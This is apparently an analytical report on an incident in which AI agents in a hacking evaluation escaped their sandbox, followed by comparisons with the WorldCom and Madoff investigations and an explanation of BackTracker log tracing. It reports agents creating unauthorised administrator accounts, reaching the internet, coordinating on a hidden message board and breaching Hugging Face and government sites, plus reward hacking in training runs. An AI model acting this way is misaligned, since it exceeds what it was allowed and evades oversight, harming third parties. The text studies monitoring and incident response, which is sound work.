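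On June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many of the numbered channels that computers use to accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

So the responders had already found most of the important facts. OpenAI doesn't say why they let the run continue, but it was probably because the activity was part of a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents in a hacking test scan and attack systems, so most alerts about them will be about harmless activity, and staff who stopped the test at every alert could never finish it.

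This explanation identified where the traffic came from but didn't establish that the agents had permission to produce it. ExploitGym asks an agent to attack one target and to work alone. The task doesn't call for messaging other agents or using a package server to get into the rest of the network. The explanation accounted for the port sweep, the least surprising of the three findings, but it also served as cover for the other two, which needed their own explanation.

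The staff also seem to have treated whether to stop the run and whether to investigate it as a single decision. Stopping a run depends on how much harm it might do in the next few hours, while the need to investigate depends on how much remains unexplained. They could have left the evaluation running and still looked further into Artifactory.

Agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory at 20:15 UTC on June 26 and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. A check of the accounts created in the previous day or so would have found both. The agents began running their own code on the server on June 29, and responders did not find an unauthorised account until July 5.

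### The outage of July 4

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overwhelmed the Artifactory server, and it went down. When responders investigated the next day, they found the unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. They concluded that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI then reported the flaw to the software's vendor. The responders opened the incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5 and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on July 6.

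The repair was quick and competent, but the investigation established only how the agents had gained control and ended once that route was closed. OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet the responders to the port sweep had identified the message board on the same server eight days earlier. A search of past alerts involving Artifactory should have turned up their findings.

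Those findings would have changed the diagnosis. The message board showed that many agents were looking for ways around their restrictions and telling each other what worked, so patching one software flaw would close one route and leave the agents searching for another. Without the message board, the compromise looks like the result of that one flaw, and a patch seems to be enough.

On July 6, less than 12 hours after the rebuild, there were three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone following up on them. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and within 16 hours they had started a new message board.

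The rebuild could also have destroyed important evidence. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rebuild cleared the old message board as a side effect. But the responders had first preserved the old server's storage, which is probably why OpenAI can now date the board's first message to the minute.

### How OpenAI traced the breach to itself

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

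Any customer would ask that, but OpenAI's agents had taken over one of the company's own servers less than two weeks earlier, during a hacking test. OpenAI could have searched its records for connections between its evaluations and Hugging Face. Many other organisations run capable agents, so it is understandable if nobody thought of this. Still, the search would have taken fairly little work, because it concerned one destination and a few days.

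A separate attack on OpenAI finally exposed the agents. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the security tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory's access permissions. Responders again linked the activity to ExploitGym, but this time they began to stop the evaluation and kept investigating. They found an account on an outside service where agents had been storing files, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

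OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to its own breach. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its evidence. Neither company could easily have made the connection alone. If Hugging Face already had the server's address on July 17, a conversation that day about who was responsible might have led to the answer three days sooner.

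The explanation "It is part of a cyber evaluation" was true on both June 27 and July 19, but responders used it to find the runs they needed to examine only on July 19. They may have done so simply because the damage was now obvious, since the agents were taking over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and not because they had become more sceptical of the explanation.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate about the July 19 alert, but the statement did not mention the earlier signs that staff had seen, which appeared in the August report.

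### What OpenAI found in its old training runs

After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of past training and evaluation runs for the origin of the behaviour. The search covered the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. One cause was that OpenAI's own training had rewarded the behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward, so checking scores would not have revealed a problem with either run.

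OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the persistent model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. A company that tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

OpenAI had adjusted its monitors to recognise the behaviour it now knew about. This is sensible for a look-back sweep, but it means the sweep could easily have missed other problems. The trends are probably more reliable than the totals, as long as the monitors missed about the same share of cases early in training as late in training.

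The sweep also helped to explain why agents misbehaved in ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. These patterns suggest that a company that can read only some of its runs should start with long ones on tasks that no model has solved.

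OpenAI's models had made other intrusions in older runs. On July 28 OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. In August it discovered that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents broke into a Medicare data portal but did not access anyone's medical records.

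Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI didn't tell the Australian authorities until September, and then wrote to a general email address. By then almost three months had passed since the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had responded. The delay after discovery is hard to excuse, because the agents' targets can't check their logs for a breach that nobody has told them about.

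### The new escalation rules

On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff who are paged about a severe alert, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to shut down an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. More generally, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor picks up concerning activity.

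On July 19, responders began stopping the evaluation more than five and a half hours after the first alert. At 14:43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. If the same rule had applied to that tool, and staff had received the page promptly, they would have had to pause the evaluation about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

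It is less clear what effect the rule would have had on June 27. The alert correctly identified a port sweep, but staff apparently thought the activity was acceptable. If "false positive" includes real events with an acceptable explanation, they could have dismissed the alert well within 30 minutes and let the evaluation continue. A deadline might encourage such dismissals, because accepting a plausible explanation is the quickest way to avoid halting a colleague's experiment.

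A second rule could prevent that. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. It includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumventing another company's security controls. Under such a list, staff would have had to escalate the message board in May and again in June, whatever they thought of the evaluation it came from. The plan also specifies which teams must take part in a response and who can approve a restart, so what one team observes is less likely to stay within that team.

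These rules govern how quickly staff must escalate and stop an agent's work. OpenAI has not published an equivalent rule for how far back they must search. It could require someone to check past alerts about the same system and search other runs for the same behaviour before approving a restart. In July, checking past alerts should have led staff to the responders' findings from June 27, and searching other runs should have led them to more of the message board.

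### Would the present monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI's monitors did not run on the July evaluations. The company says its current system would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Readers can use OpenAI's own timeline to check whether there were enough warning signs to catch before the intrusion. The first confirmed breach was at 04:38 UTC on July 11, when an agent obtained internal settings from a Hugging Face server.

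| What agents did (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|
| Reached the internet: July 8, 00:06 | 77 |
| Started the new message board: July 8, 16:01 | 61 |
| Ran code in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service: July 9, 08:30 | 44 |
| Found leaked credentials for another outside service: July 9, 18:14 | 34 |
| Shared 14 working Hugging Face logins: July 10, 09:41 | 19 |

A good monitor would probably have flagged something in time. Four of these events happened early enough, so the monitor could have missed several and OpenAI's claim would still hold. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which made their actions easier to detect. One reasoned that using a leaked login to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on.

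However, agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, so "more than a day" is a modest margin. OpenAI may just be speaking cautiously, or perhaps the monitor would not have paged staff until July 9, after the agents had broken into the application on Modal. OpenAI's claim is about the Hugging Face breach, so it could be true even if the page would have come too late to prevent the earlier break-in.

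The bigger weakness is hindsight. OpenAI says it used its investigation's findings to improve its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, then it was tested on the same incident that was used to improve it. The result shows that the monitor can recognise this attack, but is much weaker evidence that it would recognise a new one.

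OpenAI also gives no false positive rate, which matters a lot in a hacking test because even harmless runs are full of reasoning about how to break into things. METR says the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, a monitor that wrongly alerted staff to 0.1% of them would produce 40 false alarms, which a team could handle. At 1%, there would be 400, each with a 30-minute deadline, and staff would soon start looking for reasons to dismiss them.

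A fairer test would run an unmodified monitor from before the incident on the July transcripts and on transcripts from unrelated hacking evaluations. OpenAI could then publish when the monitor would first have paged staff and how many false alarms it would have raised. Even a good result would not solve the problem of June 27, when staff already knew about the message board and let the evaluation continue.

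Random sampling would probably have been too slow. About 1,200 agents had joined the message board by July 13. If there were 40,000 runs in total, that was 3% of them, and a reviewer who read 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one from an agent that had joined. But only about 50 agents had joined within the first few hours, and a reviewer would then have had to read about 2,400 transcripts for the same chance.

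### Criticism and OpenAI's answers

Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more detail within days of OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after finishing its review. When the report appeared, attention shifted to what the company had known beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* focused on the timing, noting that a team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May.

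OpenAI largely accepts this criticism, though its wording varies. In its technical report, it says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is not quite an admission of fault. In its blog post of the same day, it admits fault by saying that they "should have".

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her question about it. The omission makes the June 27 decision harder to judge, because the prompt would show what the agents had been told they could attack. If the prompt was vague, the on-call staff had more reason to treat the activity as part of the test.

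A more serious criticism came in September, when the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed OpenAI executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

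OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

Unlike the later warnings, the employees' warning concerned a gap in monitoring rather than a particular event, so there was no suspicious run to trace back. An executive who took it seriously could still have ordered a review of a sample of test runs, and from mid-May onward such a review might have found the message board.

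Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of why they were fired. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, and it has not linked the firings to the incident or to METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR.

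Without the details, an outsider can't tell who is right. In a joint letter, the three say the firings have made current employees "afraid to speak", and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. Either would make future investigations harder. Employees noticed the message board in May, weeks before any alert OpenAI has disclosed, and METR could study the intrusion only because OpenAI gave it the transcripts.

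## WorldCom and Madoff: explanations that were checked and explanations that were accepted

OpenAI's staff had a true explanation for the port sweep of June 27, but they ended their inquiry too early when they accepted it. Financial investigators have faced this problem for much longer, and official inquiries have documented two cases in unusual detail. In 2002, internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom heard an explanation for some strange accounting entries and asked for the supporting documents. Between 1992 and 2008, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly looked into the investment manager Bernard Madoff but never confirmed his trades with an independent source.

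### "Prepaid capacity" at WorldCom

WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data. Its executives wanted to report line costs of about 42% of revenue, but the real figure was often more than 50%. In 2001 and early 2002, the finance staff therefore recorded about $3.5 billion of line costs as assets instead of expenses. A company subtracts an expense from its profit at once but spreads the cost of an asset over several years, so this change raised the reported profit. The accountants called the amounts "prepaid capacity".

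Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers investigated the scheme for WorldCom's board, which they had only just joined. In *Report of Investigation* (2003), they found that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had directed the scheme with the help of the controller, David Myers.

The internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001, during a review of capital spending (money spent on long-lasting assets). They received a chart showing $2.3 billion of spending in nine months under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. The department that ran WorldCom's entire network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, a manager in Internal Audit, asked what kinds of projects made up the Corporate figure. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got, if any. Soon afterwards, someone cut the Corporate line to $204 million. The auditors' final report put it at $174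 million, excluding, according to a footnote, "Metro Lease Buyout, line costs or Corporate accruals".

Line costs were an everyday expense and should not have been in a table of capital spending. Asking why the auditors had to leave them out would have brought someone close to the answer. But the internal auditors were reviewing how the company spent money in the field, not looking for false accounts, and they left the financial statements to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. One employee also said that Internal Audit, which reported to Sullivan, did not want to be seen digging in his "backyard".

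On May 29, 2002, during a follow-up review, the auditors asked why several internal reports of capital spending disagreed. An employee who worked on the reports told them that part of the difference was prepaid capacity, about $800 million a quarter. He said he didn't understand the entries and that they should ask Myers. A colleague in property accounting gave much the same answer, though both men knew considerably more than they said.

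Myers suggested by email that there was little in capital spending to audit. Sullivan correctly told Cynthia Cooper, the head of Internal Audit, that prepaid capacity meant line costs that the company had recorded as assets. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, saying management had some things to "clean up" in a restructuring. If she had agreed, WorldCom might have written off the amounts, as Sullivan later proposed, before anyone examined them.

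Cooper's team kept investigating, and Gene Morse, one of her managers, got access to the company's journal entries, which record amounts moved from one account to another. He found the first prepaid capacity entry quickly because the amount was large and round. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations and had gained access to the accounts for a different project, had also found such entries within minutes.

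On June 17, Cooper and Smith went to see Betty Vinson, an accountant who had made one of the entries. She did not know what it was for, but said Myers or Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, would have the supporting documents. They went directly to Yates, who said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. They then went to Myers, who admitted he had no support for the entries and said he was not going to create any.

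Without those documents, Sullivan could only argue to the directors that the line costs would help earn revenue in later years and should be counted then. Some directors who were not accountants found this reasonable, and some thought that KPMG, which had recently replaced Andersen, did not understand the industry. KPMG's Farrell Malone answered that even if the theory were defensible, the company had nothing to support the entries. When Myers said he would have to create documentation, Malone replied that he had no interest in fabricated support. WorldCom disclosed the entries on June 25. Its auditors had first heard the term "prepaid capacity" 27 days earlier.

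The auditors were lucky that Myers gave in. A controller willing to forge contracts could have delayed them for weeks, and they might not have recognised the forgeries. Nobody seems to have followed up the evidence outside the company, either. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, had asked why they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's capital spending. They may have been comparing their orders with the published figures, which included billions of dollars that WorldCom had never spent on equipment.

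### The complaints about Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. He told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and limited the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, but the trades were fictitious. He confessed in December 2008, and prosecutors estimated that investors had lost between $13 billion and $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*.

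The SEC's inspector general told the US Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2003, a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. The following year, SEC examiners found emails in which employees of another firm had worked out step by step why he could not be trading that volume.

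The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's business. The first, in 1992, began when staff suspected that one of his associates was running a Ponzi scheme. The associate had placed all of his customers' money with Madoff. The SEC made sure the customers got their money back, but seems not to have considered that Madoff might have taken it from other clients. Its examiners also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks the securities each broker holds, but they got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.

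In the later inquiries, Madoff made several claims that SEC staff could have checked with outsiders but didn't. Kotz describes some of them, and the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by outside fraud experts, covers others.

| Madoff's claim | Who could have confirmed it | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
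| He traded large volumes of shares for clients | NASD, a regulator that collected brokers' trading data | Drafted a letter in 2003 but never sent it |
| He had stopped using options in January 2004 | His clients | Obtained a list of clients but didn't contact them |
| Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London | Barclays and its UK affiliate | Wrote to Barclays, which reported no recent activity and mentioned the affiliate, then stopped |
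| He traded with European firms | Those firms | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |
| He had an account at DTC | DTC | Obtained the account number in 2006 but didn't check it |

Madoff expected the last check to expose him. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* quotes him saying he thought it was "the end, game over" once the SEC had his account number.

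Madoff's answer about options was especially effective because examiners who believed it no longer had to ask who was on the other side of the trades. But one client's trade confirmations still showed options in 2005, so a call to that client could have exposed the contradiction. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2006 he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market. No one else could confirm that, but investigators could still have asked whether the trades had taken place.

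The experts later ran the kind of check the SEC had skipped. Madoff's paperwork for one client, the fund Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on January 26, 2005. DTC's records showed that his whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many. The experts also compared a second client's statements with the trades Madoff's firm had reported to NASD on four days in March 2005. For every stock they checked on each day, the client's supposed trades were 2 to 12 times the firm's entire reported volume.

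This check could have been inconclusive on a different date. On some days, Madoff's paperwork showed Fairfield's whole portfolio in US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions can also hold, so finding none at DTC would have proved little. Madoff's clients couldn't have run the check themselves, because neither they nor their auditors had a right to the trading data. They also couldn't get independent confirmation from the custodian of their shares, because the custodian was Madoff's own firm.

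SEC staff gave mundane reasons for not checking. Those who drafted the letter to NASD thought the data would take too long to review. Their managers then moved them to another project, and they never finished the examination. The second team believed that contacting Madoff's clients might expose them to legal liability. Both teams concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders. A broker can only do this if the customers' trades are real, so the teams were assuming that the trades were real, which the complaints had questioned. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced their work.

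The failed inquiries also helped Madoff find new victims. When potential investors hesitated, he told them the SEC had already examined his firm. Inside a company, the next reviewer may similarly treat a dismissed alert as proof that the activity is acceptable.

### What an explanation is worth

Suppose that 5% of alerts of some kind involve wrongdoing, so that 2,000 alerts include 100 guilty people and 1,900 innocent ones. If 95% of the innocent people and 90% of the guilty ones could give a plausible explanation, then 1,805 innocent people and 90 guilty people would do so. The guilty make up 4.7% of that group, so a plausible explanation should barely reduce the investigator's suspicion.

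Now suppose the investigator looks at an independent record, which matches the story of 95% of the innocent but only 5% of the guilty. A match lowers the chance of wrongdoing to 0.3%, and a mismatch raises it to 50%.

| What the investigator learns | Share of innocent cases | Share of guilty cases | Chance of wrongdoing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible explanation | 95% | 90% | 4.7% |
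| There is no plausible explanation | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| An independent record matches | 95% | 5% | 0.3% |
| An independent record doesn't match | 5% | 95% | 50% |

The general rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem, is

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × (share of guilty cases ÷ share of innocent cases).

For the explanation, the ratio in brackets is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, which hardly changes the odds. For the record, it is 1/19 if the record matches and 19 if it doesn't. A convincing explanation is evidence of innocence only if innocent people are more likely than guilty ones to give one that convincing, so guilty people can hide behind ordinary explanations.

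Asking the same person again doesn't help much. If they gave a plausible explanation in each of five separate inquiries, and each counted as independent evidence, the chance of wrongdoing would still be 3.9%. In practice it would be higher, because someone who can explain away wrongdoing in one interview can probably do it again.

A record that the suspect can alter, such as the DTC records the SEC got from Madoff in 1992, is no better than an explanation. If 90% of the guilty could supply a convincing forgery, a matching record would leave the chance of wrongdoing at 4.7%, the same as a spoken explanation does. The reasons an AI agent gives for its actions can also sway AI monitors. A log that the agent's own software did not write is a better check.

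Missing records are also weaker evidence of wrongdoing at a company that keeps poor records. Beresford and colleagues found that WorldCom's accountants considered it acceptable to make entries of hundreds of millions of dollars based on only an email or a spoken instruction. Suppose that 5% of entries at such a company were dishonest, and that 95% of the dishonest entries and half of the honest ones lacked documents. Learning that an entry was undocumented would then raise the chance that it was dishonest only from 5% to 9%. The auditors had stronger evidence than missing documents, because the people responsible for the entries could not explain what the entries were for. A company that documents its ordinary work well can learn far more from a missing record.

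All of these percentages are invented, and the right starting probability varies a lot from case to case. After the detailed complaint of 2005, an SEC investigator might reasonably have put the chance that Madoff was a fraud at 50%. A plausible answer from Madoff would have lowered that only to 49%, while a mismatch between his claimed holdings and DTC's records would have raised it to 95%.

Explanations are still worth hearing, because an investigator can use them to work out what to look for. If WorldCom had really paid for capacity in advance, it should have had contracts and invoices. If Barclays had been clearing trades for Madoff's brokers, its records should have included those trades.

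### How auditors test what managers tell them

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies. Several of its standards require auditors to seek evidence beyond managers' explanations.

Its standard on fraud, AS 2401, requires auditors to test journal entries, because senior managers can order false ones that bypass a company's usual controls. Auditors make sure they have the full list of entries, choose some with suspicious features and ask for the supporting documents. The features include:

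- round numbers;
- accounts that the company seldom uses;
- entries by people who do not normally make them;
- entries made at or after the end of a period with little explanation.

The prepaid capacity entries would have stood out. For the first quarter of 2002, Vinson entered $718 million on April 12 and $100 million on April 17, after the quarter had ended. Beresford and colleagues used similar features to search WorldCom's revenue accounts, looking for entries that were large and round, made after the quarter closed, or in an account few people could see. They identified $958 million of improper revenue, and their accounting advisers found another $1.1 billion that was questionable.

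A fraudster who knows these criteria can split a large entry into smaller, uneven ones. Partly for this reason, another PCAOB standard, AS 2301, requires auditors to make some checks unpredictable. They might test an account they would normally consider too small to matter, or visit a site unannounced. A random sample has the same advantage, because a fraudster can't predict which entries it will include.

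WorldCom's two reviews of capital spending show how much difference surprise can make. Sullivan learned of the first in August 2001 and immediately tried to narrow its scope. Internal Audit had planned the follow-up for late 2002 or 2003 but brought it forward to May 2002. Employees gave Beresford and colleagues conflicting reasons for the change, but it meant that the auditors began the review before the restructuring in which Sullivan planned to deal with the entries.

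Auditors also ask outsiders for confirmation, for instance by writing to a company's customers to ask what they owe it. The PCAOB replaced its confirmation standard, which was more than 30 years old, with AS 2310 for PCAOB audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It keeps the requirement to confirm what customers owe and, as CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reports, extends it to cash that other institutions hold for the company. Instead of requesting confirmation, auditors can look directly at the outside institution's records. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Adoption of New AS 2310* explains that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone.

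According to the notice in the Federal Register, the auditor must choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. If the company handled the requests, it could hold back any that might expose a problem, or forge the replies. SEC staff gave Madoff a similar opportunity in 1992 when they let him supply the DTC records.

Somebody must also act on the replies. In the last Madoff investigation, staff asked NASD whether he held any options on a certain date. NASD said he held none, and the staff took no further steps.

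### Screening by first digits

Auditors sometimes screen accounts with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many natural collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

About 30.1% should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, 9.7% with 4 and only 4.6% with 9. For example, if a company grows at a steady rate, its sales must double to get from $1 million to $2 million, but need to grow by only 11% to get from $9 million to $10 million. Its sales figure therefore begins with 1 for much longer than it begins with 9.

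People who invent numbers often don't reproduce this pattern. For example, suppose an employee can approve invoices of up to $5,000 alone and submits hundreds of false ones for slightly less. Far too many invoice amounts will begin with a 4, and an auditor can ask to see those invoices.

The method is poor at finding a few large false entries. Suppose a company makes 100,000 journal entries in a quarter and two of them are false, as with WorldCom's entries of April 2002. They can change the share of entries that begin with any given digit by at most 0.002 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the share beginning with 1 by about 0.15 points. An auditor who sorted the same entries by size would probably see the false ones at once.

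Honest accounts can also depart from Benford's law. A company that sells mostly $49 subscriptions will have more leading fours than the law predicts. The law doesn't apply well to numbers that fall within a narrow range, or to many of the numbers in agents' logs, such as identifiers that software assigns in sequence. A departure is at best a reason to look at a group of records, and is weak evidence about any particular record.

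### How frauds come to light

Internal audits uncovered about 15% of the frauds in the ACFE's 2026 study, while tips uncovered 43%. The median fraud lasted 12 months, but according to Porte Brown, a third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.

The 43% is the share of discovered frauds that came to light through a tip, not the share of tips that led to a discovery. Madoff's fraud lasted at least 16 years despite six substantive complaints, and ended with his confession. The figure doesn't count tips that failed as these did, so it can't be used to tell how common they are.

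Staff in three of WorldCom's accounting groups knew about the false entries long before Internal Audit did. Some refused to make them, and one accountant would not assign the $818 million to particular assets. But members of her group told Beresford and colleagues that they had nowhere to take their complaints, because they understood that Internal Audit reported to Sullivan. A reporting channel that bypassed him might have led the auditors to the entries months earlier.

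### The cost of disbelieving everyone

Responding to these cases by treating every explanation as a lie would take investigators a very long time. Suppose that, for the same 2,000 alerts, a full investigation takes 40 hours per alert and always finds the truth, while checking one independent record takes an hour.

| Policy | Guilty people investigated | Innocent people investigated | Total hours |
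|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate everyone | 100 | 1,900 | 80,000 |
| Investigate only people with no plausible explanation | 10 | 95 | 4,200 |
| Check a record for everyone, then investigate mismatches | 95 | 95 | 9,600 |

Accepting plausible explanations takes the least time, but it misses 90 of the 100 guilty people. Checking one record in every case takes a little over twice as long and misses five. Investigating everyone would catch those five, but it would take another 70,000 hours and put 1,900 innocent people through a full investigation. Staff who expect that treatment may stop reporting their own mistakes, or avoid legitimate work that tends to set off alerts.

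The comparison depends on a record that is quick to check and that wrongdoers can't easily alter. If the check took 30 hours instead of one, the third policy would take nearly 68,000 hours, and there would be little reason to prefer it to investigating everyone. The SEC staff who never sent the letter to NASD worried about how long a check would take, but they could have asked for less data. The experts who later examined Madoff's trades needed only 14 stocks and four days to find the discrepancy.

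Checking a record is also less insulting than telling someone you don't believe them. An auditor who writes to a company's bank every year isn't accusing anyone, because auditors do this for every company. Cooper also avoided having to call Sullivan a liar by asking three of his accountants for the documents that should have existed if the entries were proper.

The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended a similar compromise. It wanted staff to verify a sample of trades or balances with an independent third party whenever an examination involved specific allegations of fraud. This rule would have applied to the 2004 and 2005 examinations, and staff would have had to follow it no matter how plausible they found Madoff's answers.

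## BackTracker: following a suspicious event back to its cause

WorldCom's auditors began with one strange accounting entry and worked back to the people responsible for it. An investigator can work back through a computer's log in much the same way, but the log may gain a million events a day, nearly all unrelated to the problem. In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan published BackTracker, a program that picks out the events that could have led to a suspicious one. *SoK: History is a Vast Early Warning System* (Inam et al., 2023), a survey of the field, describes BackTracker as the first demonstration of this way of investigating intrusions.

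### Reading the log in reverse

BackTracker mainly tracks files and processes (running programs). It logs the events through which one of these objects can affect another. A process affects any process it starts and any file it writes, and a file affects any process that reads it. BackTracker treats data arriving over the network as a file that the receiving process reads.

An investigation starts at a detection point, an object that the investigator knows was wrong by a certain time. BackTracker adds this object to a graph, sets that time as the object's time limit, and reads the log backward. Whenever an event affected an object in the graph before that object's limit, BackTracker adds the source of the event and draws an arrow from the source to the object. The source's limit is the time of that event, because anything that happened to the source later could not have influenced the event.

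For example, suppose an administrator notices at 10:15 that something has altered a computer's login program. The log contains eight events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The web server receives data from an outside address |
| 10:02 | The web server starts a command shell |
| 10:04 | The shell writes a file called "helper" |
| 10:05 | A backup program writes a file called "archive" |
| 10:06 | The scheduler, which runs routine jobs, starts process P |
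| 10:07 | P reads "helper" |
| 10:09 | P changes the login program |
| 10:11 | P reads a file called "calendar" |

BackTracker begins with the login program. It skips the 10:11 event, because "calendar" affected only P, and P isn't in the graph yet. P changed the login program at 10:09, so P joins the graph with a limit of 10:09. "Helper" and the scheduler affected P before then, so they join too. The backup program affected nothing in the graph, so it stays out. The shell wrote "helper" at 10:04, in time for P to read it, so the shell joins. The web server that started the shell joins next, followed by the outside address that sent the server data.

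In the finished graph, a chain runs from the outside address to the web server, the shell, "helper", P and the login program. The scheduler also has an arrow to P. The administrator can examine what the web server received at 10:00, which is probably how the intruder got in. The graph contains everything that *could* have contributed, so a person still has to work out that the scheduler's activity was routine.

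If the 10:07 event were missing from the log, P's only remaining link would be to the scheduler. The trace would end there, and the obvious but false conclusion would be that a routine job updated the login program, even though nobody had intended to deceive anyone. Losing the 10:04 event would do less harm, because the administrator would still reach "helper" and could ask where it came from.

If the log showed that the shell wrote "helper" but not when, BackTracker couldn't tell whether this happened before P read the file. Accepting all undated events would keep the true chain but add false ones. A wrong time is worse than a missing one because the administrator would have no sign of the error. If the shell's entry were timed at 10:08, for example, BackTracker would discard it as too late. On a single machine, BackTracker avoids wrong times by numbering events in order instead of relying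 on a clock, but logs from several machines have no shared numbering.

Kimm, Mishra and Sekar, computer scientists at Stony Brook University, warn that histories reconstructed from real audit logs can have gaps and errors of this kind, even though investigators widely regard those logs as the most comprehensive source. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model repeatedly queries the logs and filters the results, partly because a trace that follows only recorded links stops when one is missing. A model might well guess that "helper" was involved, which would be a useful lead, but the administrator should keep guessed links separate from recorded ones.

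### The original tests

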